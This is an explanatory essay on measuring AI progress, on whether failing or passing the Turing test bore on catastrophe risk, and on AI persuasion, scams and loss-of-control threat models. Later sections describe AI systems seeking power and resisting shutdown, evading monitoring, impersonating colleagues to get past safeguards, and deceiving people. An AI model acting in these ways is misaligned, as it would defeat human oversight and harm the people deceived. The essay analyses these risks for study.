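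Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Because some differences between models are lost in a single score, Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

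GPT-5, released a year before GPT-6 Astra, has a score of 150. The index has no meaningful zero, so the newer model's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale.

Differences on the index are more meaningful than ratios, but they depend on the assumed curve. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that other curves would fit the data about as well and give different gaps. It also notes that the benchmarks change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while designers wrote tests that were only slightly harder but much better at separating similar models, index scores might keep rising at the same pace. This can be detected mathematically only if all the benchmarks' curves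 have the same basic shape, and they don't.

The same essay explains how the index can have risen in roughly a straight line over time while time horizons have risen faster and faster. Both can describe the same progress, because the horizon behaves roughly like 10 raised to a multiple of the total score on METR's tasks. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends mostly on the units. If hours were the right unit of ability, Claude Opus 4.6 would have added more ability in under three months (seven hours) than all earlier AI research had (five hours), which is hard to believe.

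### Is progress speeding up?

Changes in the pace of progress should be easier to measure than the pace itself, because measuring them only requires the units to stay the same over time. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that rewards correct answers, because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, but it had too little early data to be confident. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

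METR later examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The comparison relies on the Capabilities Index, so "twice as fast" means about twice as many index points per month.

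METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both suggest that AI progress is accelerating, but they are not fully independent evidence. Both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and developers have focused on such tasks, so a speed-up confined to them would appear in both measures.

A speed-up would be easier to interpret if the test had a more natural unit. For example, a test of how well a model chooses experiments could have the model design them and a separate coding agent run them. A model that chooses well should need less computing power to reach a given result, and computing power has a true zero, so "twice as efficient" would have a definite meaning. Better programming couldn't explain a gain, because every model would use the same coding agent.

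Even a test like this would only cover problems where an experiment eventually shows whether the choice was good. METR's November update included tasks without that kind of feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure the models' current ability rather than their rate of improvement, but they fit Epoch AI's caution about tasks whose answers are hard to check.

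### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

People often describe rising benchmark scores as progress in "reasoning" or "knowledge". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how well such labels were supported. As Branford and Kraft recount, more than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or did not define it, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

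According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the review also found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. If two equally good models each answer half of a 200-question test correctly on average, chance alone will often separate their scores by at least five percentage points, and many announced improvements are smaller than that.

A larger comparison in September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labelled with. It compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If the labels are accurate, tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, so reasoning tests should agree with one another more than with knowledge tests. This mostly didn't happen. Apart from summarisation, tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as tests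 of the same one.

Desai and colleagues also found that a shared format predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed about twice as well as a shared subject did. Tests in which another language model grades the answers formed their own group. If models learn to write answers that these graders score highly, scores on all of these tests could rise together without a matching gain in ability.

The researchers also found tests that seem to be mislabelled. In one question from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A few years of rising BBQ scores could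 therefore look like falling prejudice when the models had only become better at understanding the questions.

These results undermine claims that one mental ability is advancing faster than another. They are less of a problem for a general measure such as Epoch AI's index, and may even support it, because averaging many tests makes the most sense when the tests mostly agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability could explain much of the agreement. But they compared rankings, which can't show how fast models are improving. Two tests could rank the same fifty models in the same order even if one showed steady progress and the other a sudden jump.

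### Scores and real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR says its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone familiar with the project would need less time. The tasks also have clear goals and are marked automatically. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Marked by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they are roughly level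 on the Capabilities Index. If the index can fail to show a difference that large between two models released in the same season, it could also fail to show one between this year's models and last year's.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that staff had given its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 23% of these tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. Even among tasks of this length, success in October ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users up to 79% for monitoring training runs.

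If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work must be slightly shorter than the typical task in that range, perhaps two and a half hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is a work week, about 16 times as long. This rough comparison assumes that OpenAI's agents ran on a model about as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks put the horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. For models matched by their index scores, the gap is 33 times. Data from Google give similar results. Naam concludes that performance on real work is behind the charts and improving much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

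The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of the requests that staff give an agent are impossible or hopelessly vague, the agent can't reach 80% success however good it becomes, and its 80% horizon will hardly change. Naam responds in an addendum to this objection and to the concern that the index may be a poor basis for estimating METR horizons. OpenAI's own figures show rapid improvement at the 50% level, where impossible requests matter less. The odds of success on its two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

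Even that rise is an imperfect measure of how much the agent improved, because staff choose what to delegate. Over seven months they may have learned which jobs an agent can handle, which would raise the success rate with no change in the agent. They may also have started to trust it with harder jobs, which would lower the rate. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but fixed tasks are less like real work.

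### Which claims about pace hold up?

The best-supported claim is that AI systems have improved very quickly at technical tasks with checkable answers. The length of the METR tasks they can complete has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period, and the re-analyses barely change that rate. Recent progress has probably been faster than the long-run average, at least in programming and mathematics. The claim that "AI doubles every four months" goes too far, because nobody has a unit for measuring general ability.

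How much the gap between benchmarks and real work matters depends on whether it is growing, so the gap doesn't on its own make the trend irrelevant. Extending METR's trend from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, requires 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in mid-2028, and at the slower long-run rate of 6.5 months, around the end of 2029. If the horizon on real work is always a sixteenth as long, it needs another four doublings, which adds a little over fourteen months at the faster rate. A large but constant gap therefore delays the forecast by only a year or so, whereas a gap that keeps widening, as Naam believes it does, could delay it by many years.

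Seven months of data from one company can't settle which it is. No one has tested AI on tasks close to a year long, and a trend measured on tasks that last hours or days might not continue that far. Longer records of ordinary work, with the same kinds of task in each period, would help more than another exam on which AI initially scores 5%.

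## Did failure on the Turing test show that catastrophe was remote?

When machines were still failing the Turing test, some academics took this as a reason not to fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had judged the 2008 Loebner contest, made this case in the *Financial Times* in January 2016. Language models passed the three-party test nine years later, so we can now check which parts of his argument held up.

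### Floridi's argument

Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, was answering Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines had made "no progress" on the Turing test, and programs still tried to fool judges with tricks from the 1960s.
2. Existing "smart" technologies succeed because people adapt the world to suit them, not because they understand it, so they are not a step towards full AI.
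3. Faster computers don't change this, because computing power is not intelligence.
4. Only full AI could come to dominate humanity. (Floridi leaves this unstated, but his conclusion needs it.)
5. Fears of superintelligent machines are therefore "scientifically unjustified".

He compared existing technology to climbing a tree, which doesn't bring anyone closer to walking on the moon. For example, robots work well in car factories because engineers build the whole factory around them.

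His evidence about the test came from the Loebner Prize. A judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program, which won that year's consolation prize, answered, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." The question is a Winograd schema, like the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

Floridi also misstated the pass mark. He wrote that a machine passes if the judge can't tell the difference 70% of the time, but Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Eugene Goostman had already met Turing's figure in 2014, though its success gave people little reason for alarm.

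Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, made a milder case in 2015 in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, published by the World Economic Forum. He too pointed out that nobody had won the Loebner Prize's main award, but concluded only that there was no need to "hit the panic button just yet".

Prescott's main reason was that he expected people to use each improvement in AI to improve themselves, so a malevolent AI would have to outwit humans together with whatever AI remained loyal to them. He noted that the best chess players were teams of a human and a computer. This argument doesn't depend on test scores, so it could still hold if an AI passed the Turing test, but it has two gaps. A team beats a computer playing alone only while the human adds something the computer lacks, which may not continue as computers improve. The argument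 also assumes that some powerful AI systems will stay loyal, which people who fear a loss of control doubt.

### Did the low scores mean that AI had stalled?

Floridi was right that the contest programs had hardly improved. But the entrants were mostly amateurs, and the important research was happening elsewhere. The week his article appeared, Google DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go that March. By 2019, three years after Floridi had used a Winograd schema to illustrate the lack of progress, language models had beaten the Winograd schemas.

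Floridi did better as a short-term forecaster. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2018. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plate of it if a program won the Loebner gold medal by July 2018, and he never had to. He recalled the bet in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022) and added that no AI had ever cleared this "really, very low bar". OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, and GPT-4 came close to passing the two-party test in 2023.

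In the 2022 article, Floridi also sensibly warns about extending trends. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated from the growth of farmed turkeys since 1929 that they would be as big as humans in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. He argues that growth that looks exponential may follow an S-shaped curve and level off. But an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the start, so someone who sees no progress during that stretch and expects none later is also extending a trend without justification.

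### Danger without humanlikeness

The usual argument for fearing superintelligence does not depend on machines seeming human. Nick Bostrom (2014) and Stuart Russell (2019) popularised it in books, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines it in detail.

Suppose that an AI system is much better than people at choosing actions that achieve a goal, and that its goal differs from what its makers intended. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and the system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off first. It would therefore have an incentive to gain power and avoid being stopped, even if nobody had designed it to seek power. This incentive is called instrumental because power is only a means to the goal. In the same way, a chess program captures pieces because that usually helps it achieve checkmate.

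People disagree about whether real systems will have goals like this and whether they could defeat human attempts to control them. But a system could be dangerous in this way and still fail every Turing test, for instance because it said it was a machine or answered every question in equations.

Floridi's evidence was still useful. A machine able to outmanoeuvre humanity would need to know a great deal about the world, and could probably tell whether a car or a parking space was too small. The contest results and the evident limits of Deep Blue and Watson were good reason to think no machine of 2016 could take over, but they were a poor guide to how long that would remain true.

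### Keen's reply

The writer Andrew Keen replied a week later in *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (The Next Web, 2016). He objected, fairly, that Floridi had drawn a sweeping conclusion from one answer by one program, and that what hasn't happened yet may still happen.

Keen also corrected the date of the parking-space exchange from 2015 to 2014. The mistake was easy to make because the same program, Rose, won in both years, as The Next Web (2015) reported. It did not affect the argument. According to a comment on Slashdot's *Rose wins 2015 Loebner contest but big prize remains unclaimed*, Rose was just as evasive in 2015 when a judge asked about a bed that was too big for a room.

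The rest of the reply is weaker. Keen relied heavily on the fame of worried people such as Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and he called Floridi a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher. As evidence of progress, he noted that Rose had scored 107 out of 120 (89%) for the relevance, correctness and clarity of its answers. But Rose had dodged such a simple question that its score is better evidence of generous marking than of progress.

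Keen also appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Floridi had already objected that the law was reaching physical limits and that it measured computing power, not intelligence, and Keen answered neither point. More computing power later mattered a great deal for language models, but Keen gave no reason to expect that. By describing the threat as a "self-conscious machine", he accepted that a machine must have something like a human mind to be dangerous, an assumption he should have challenged.

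### What no score could settle

Floridi's case rested on a claim about understanding as well as on the Turing test, though Keen wrote as if it rested on the test alone. Every computer is a version of the Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of computation, and in Floridi's view such a machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions. No test score can settle whether he is right. In 2022 he called passing the Turing test a necessary but insufficient condition for intelligence, like a driving test that an unsafe driver can pass. On this view, language models could pass the Turing test without understanding anything.

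Floridi has changed his argument very little. Much of the 2022 article repeats his 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, almost word for word. Both illustrate the state of AI with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to praise Hitler. The 2022 article also mentions GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, but only as another case of machines remaining "just machines". In 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, he was still describing AI as agency without intelligence.

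This position is consistent, but it makes his use of the Turing test one-sided. If the failures were evidence that full AI was far away, passing must be at least some evidence that it is closer. Dismissing a pass as uninformative because the machine still doesn't understand would mean that the failures can't have been very important either.

Floridi's idea of agency without intelligence also weakens his reassurance. He thinks machines can outperform us at more and more tasks, such as landing an aircraft, "without having to be intelligent at all". If so, a machine might also carry out a harmful plan without understanding it. He could reply that machines succeed only in surroundings that people have adapted for them, so they would be helpless elsewhere. That may be a limit, but by his own account people keep filling the world with devices, sensors and data that suit machines, so the limit matters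 less every year.

Floridi agreed that an ultraintelligent machine would put us in deep trouble, and wrote that if one were merely a long way off, we should panic immediately. He therefore had to show that such machines were utterly implausible, not just remote. Fifty years of failed chatbots couldn't show that, since we would expect the same failures if such machines were possible but nobody had yet discovered how to build them.

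### Turing's own warning

Turing drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same mathematical model. In a May 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he explained that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour can be predicted by calculation. If the brain is such a machine, a computer with enough storage and the right program could behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions, and that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

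He then predicted that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose typed answers were extremely hard to tell from a man's. Later in the talk, he warned separately that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, and asked, "then where should we be?" He thought people might stay in charge by switching it off at the right moments, but that the experience would still humble them.

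Turing compared the danger from machines to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which nobody worries about because they have not become much cleverer in all the time we have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He predicted successful imitation within fifty years but put the danger on a much longer and vaguer timescale.

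In another lecture from about the same time, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. His reasons were that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, neither of which requires a machine to pass as human.

Turing enjoyed provoking people, and some scholars treat these remarks as jokes. But he made similar points every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that he was at least partly serious. In the BBC talk, he also said that speakers on this subject usually comfort their listeners by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and that he could offer no such comfort.

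### Would any milestone serve as an alarm?

Waiting for a better sign than the Turing test before worrying may not work either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no sign would be clear enough. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10%.

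Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they try to seem calm and take everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In his view, a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by showing everyone that they won't look silly for leaving. He expects signs that AGI is close to be more like smoke, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean.

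A technology can seem distant even to its inventors until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped to achieve it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and oversaw the first one three years later. These cases are hand-picked, and as Floridi points out against careless uses of them, the fact that people once thought flying impossible doesn't make immortality likely. They still show that an expert's confident prediction that a technology is decades away can be weak evidence.

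Yudkowsky also questioned a conference panel of well-known researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One of their examples was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, when the best result was between 50 and 60%. That forecast had about a year left when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. It probably came true, but only just, since language models reached about 90% in 2019.

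Surveys of machine learning researchers were no more reassuring, because the forecasts varied widely with the question. Researchers asked about occupations gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over all of them within 121 years. Those asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave the same chance within 44 years. Part of the gap may exist because the first group had to estimate dates for several individual occupations beforehand, but such a large difference suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

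Yudkowsky also thinks people have good reason to discount each milestone after a machine reaches it, because we don't know in advance which impressive tasks have an easy shortcut, and machines tend to master those tasks first. Deep Blue's win was some evidence of progress in AI, but it mostly showed that a computer could play chess well without much general ability. He thought AlphaGo was a more significant sign because its methods were more general, but he expected people to dispute that too.

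Katja Grace, who led the survey, disagreed about the importance of alarms, pointing out that people often ignore even real fire alarms (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

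Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. A summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among dangers that people came to take seriously without any one event raising the alarm. She agrees that embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react, but she doesn't think it paralyses them.

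The reaction to machines passing the Turing test supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point. The test was among the most famous milestones in AI, and some people had expected a pass to mean that AGI was imminent. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that machines have now reached this and several other proposed milestones, including chess and Go, yet most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI systems can now do so, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

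Some of this discounting was reasonable. GPT-4.5's success showed that AI had improved greatly since Eugene Goostman, but also that a slangy persona and a few minutes of small talk were enough to win. Yudkowsky's broader claim, that people would remain about equally uncertain until very near the end, seems weaker, because measurements such as METR's time horizons now give far better evidence about the pace of progress than anyone had in 2017. People still disagree about how far to extend the trend.

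If people do need an alarm, Grace suggests building one. Researchers would choose a measurable benchmark in advance, persuade respected authorities that it matters, and agree on the precautions to take if an AI system reaches a certain score. Nobody had done this for the Turing test, so there was no agreed response when a machine passed. Even with such a plan, Yudkowsky's point about shortcuts would apply. A system might reach the chosen score more easily than anyone expected, and its developers could then argue that the precautions were no longer necessary.

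## Does the ability to pass as human make catastrophe more likely?

Floridi treated failure on the Turing test as a reason for calm. Among those who have treated a pass as a reason for alarm, Kevin Korb, an AI researcher at Monash University in Australia, went furthest. In *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?*, published in the week of Eugene Goostman's win, Korb (2014) held that passing a genuine Turing test would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence takes off exponentially.

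### From a pass to runaway intelligence

Korb's reasoning comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good pointed out that people could put a general AI to work on improving itself. The improved version would be better at making improvements, and so on, until the machine was far more intelligent than people. Korb adds that a machine able to pass a genuine test would be intelligent enough to start this process.

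Korb did not think Goostman had passed a Turing test. In his own version of the article, he wrote that turning Turing's 30% forecast into a pass mark was "an absurd abuse of his caution". He also noted that programs fool people more easily when they imitate someone with limited knowledge or a narrow range of behaviour. He dismissed every prediction of success before 2029 as silly, and thought 500 years was a reasonable estimate for modelling a human brain in software.

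The passes since 2025 overcome the first of these objections better than the second. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is far above Turing's 30%, and GPT-5 passed in fifteen-minute games. But both models relied on the slangy persona, which excuses short answers, though it hides much less than Goostman's did. Korb also wanted a test that would establish something close to human-level intelligence, and a few minutes of small talk can't do that, so he could reasonably say that nobody has run a genuine test yet.

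But he never specified how long a genuine test lasts or who judges it. If "genuine" means any test that only a human-level intelligence could pass, the argument no longer depends on the Turing test, only on Good's claim.

Good's claim also requires more than ordinary human intelligence. Most people could not improve a language model. A machine has some advantages over them, since its owners can run thousands of copies around the clock, and perhaps those copies could learn how. But Korb himself complained that progress in designing software had been "comparatively painfully slow", so it is odd to expect rapid gains from a machine that is only as clever as the people making that progress.

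OpenAI and Google DeepMind now look for AI self-improvement directly, using thresholds that do not require a model to pass as human. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sets two. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The equivalent level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a model that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

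AI research sped up after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had before. A defender of Korb might cite this timing, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, because better language models would produce both. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate did not contribute to AI research.

### The test that went "whooshing by"

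In late 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that the Turing test had gone "whooshing by" while people mostly carried on with their lives, which he took as a good sign of how well people adapt. Marcus replied in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself* that AI had not passed the test. In Jones and Bergen's first study, people did better than the machines, and ELIZA beat GPT-3.5.

Marcus was right at the time. Two years later, after the first passes in three-party tests, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeated a version of the remark under the company's name. It refers to the "popular conception" of the test, which is vague enough to cover almost any date. Altman was even looser about the date in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview for Conversations with Tyler, where he said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had offered a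 first glimmer of passing "the spiritual Turing test".

If the passes had set off a rapid runaway, daily life would have changed noticeably. It hasn't, which is good evidence against a fast version of Korb's claim, provided the passes were genuine in his sense. It is much weaker evidence that no catastrophe is coming. OpenAI expects daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" even during rapid progress, because people's habits change slowly, and it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic in the same essay. If life would feel normal whether or not a disaster was five years away, then the fact that it feels normal now is almost no evidence either way.

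The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity to be an unmistakable break, while Altman thinks the transformation begins with people still in control and ordinary life going on (Fortune, July 2026). If Altman is right, a few uneventful years should not reassure anyone.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of a danger that does not require runaway AI. His essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in *The Atlantic* in 2023, compared machines that pass as human to forged money. When forgeries are common, people stop trusting real notes too, so the harm spreads beyond the shopkeeper who accepts a bad one. Dennett feared that machines posing as people would destroy trust in the same way, and that democracy could not survive without it. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to punish anyone who made them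 or passed them on.

In the statement from UC San Diego, Cameron Jones draws on his experiments to advise people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. His co-author Benjamin Bergen lists what the owners of bots that pass as human might want, including people's social security numbers, votes and money.

The experiments may understate this danger because an interrogator in a Turing test is looking for a machine, whereas someone who receives a friendly message usually isn't. But the recipient can take a week to reply, ask for a phone call or consult a relative, none of which the interrogator can do.

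Jones also describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models" and concludes that they are very good at it. That is a fair reading of the results, because a model that wins has kept up a false identity under direct questioning. But the researchers told the models to lie, so the win rates measure how well a model deceives people when told to, which is what matters for fraud, and not how often it would deceive people, or the researchers evaluating it, without instructions.

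### How persuasive are the machines?

Passing as human is different from changing what people think or do. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation moved people's agreement with a political statement by about nine points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

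Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue with each of them about it. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

A model may not need to pass as human to persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 without telling them which. About three quarters of those who faced GPT-4 realised it was a machine. Yet when the model had some personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leanings, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions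 only straight after the debate, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

So a machine doesn't have to pass as human to be persuasive. According to the summary of his interview, Altman worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for advice knowing that they are talking to a machine, and a slight bias in the answers could still shift opinion.

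Passing as human could still help a campaign reach people who would ignore a bot. Suppose, using invented audience figures, that a campaign messages a million people and one in a hundred talks to its bot for ten minutes. If each of those 10,000 moves by nine points and 40% of the change lasts a month, their average shift after a month is 3.6 points, or 0.036 points across the whole million. If the bot passed as human and got ten times as many people to talk, the overall shift would rise to 0.36 points, enough to matter only in a very close election. Experiments with paid participants provide little evidence about whether passing as human would get more people to talk, because the participants have already agreed to do so.

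They are also weak evidence about behaviour, because someone who reports a different opinion may not act on it. Google DeepMind (2026) addresses this in its method for studying manipulation. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each participant to a comparison group without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model with no explicit instruction to do so. Afterwards they measure both what participants think and what they do. The third group shows whether a model tries to manipulate people without being asked to.

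### Scams

Fraud depends more heavily on passing as human, since few people would send money to an online romantic partner they knew to be a bot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues had an AI system look up public information about each target and write them a tailored email. The study split 101 participants into four groups. Of those who got the AI system's emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam. With about 25 people in each group, it is very uncertain whether the AI system really matches the experts, but much less uncertain that both do better than ordinary spam. Clicking a link is also only the first step towards losing money.

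Gressel and colleagues (2025) tested trust directly in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For a week, about twenty volunteers exchanged messages with human operators and an AI agent, without knowing that one of their partners was a machine. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and 46% of them complied with its request at the end, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample is very small, but the experiment ran far longer than the fifteen-minute conversations with GPT-5 in Jones and Bergen's study, and the agent stayed in character throughout.

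Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance scams. They estimated that 87% of the labour consists of routine conversation that a language model could take over. If so, these models will mainly make an existing crime cheaper. A gang that once needed a room full of typists could run the same scripts on a few computers and approach many more people.

### From many victims to a catastrophe

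These harms are serious, but fraud would have to grow enormously to count as a catastrophe. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A scam that takes $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to reach $200 billion, and even that would be a financial disaster that didn't involve mass death or loss of human control.

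To cause mass death, an attacker whose main asset is a convincing bot would still need several other things:

1. a target who controls something deadly enough, or a very large number of people who will act on the lie;
2. a way past checks made outside the chat, such as a phone call or a second person's signature;
3. whatever materials, access or technical knowledge the attack requires;
4. enough time before anyone notices and stops it.

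A loss of control has different requirements. An AI system would have to pursue aims that conflict with those of its operators, work towards them for a long time without direction, avoid monitoring, obtain money and computing power, and survive attempts to shut it down. OpenAI's framework treats several of these as separate abilities that need more research. Deceiving people appears there as one part of "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". (Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access or information.)

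The ability to pass as human may add little to the risk of catastrophe, partly because human criminals already have it. A terrorist group that doesn't know how to make a weapon won't learn from a chatbot just because it talks like a person. The ability helps such a group only when it lacks enough convincing people, as in fraud and propaganda, where a bot can hold thousands of conversations at once.

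An AI system acting for itself is in a different position because it starts without a body or a bank account. If it could pass as a person by text, it could hire someone to rent a building or sign for a parcel, and that person would have no reason to refuse. Most safeguards also rely partly on human employees, so a system that can impersonate a colleague has more ways around those safeguards. The ability to pass as human therefore makes catastrophe somewhat more likely, but mainly for systems that already have most of the other abilities on the list. GPT-4.5 lacked most of those abilities, so its success in the Turing test was a much better reason to worry about fraud than about a takeover.

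### How institutions class manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework for tracking serious AI risks, published in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the April 2025 version, which covers a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

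OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it fails. It probably doesn't fail "measurable", given the experiments above. It is more likely to fail the last two, because propaganda is old and its effects usually build up slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now relies on rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

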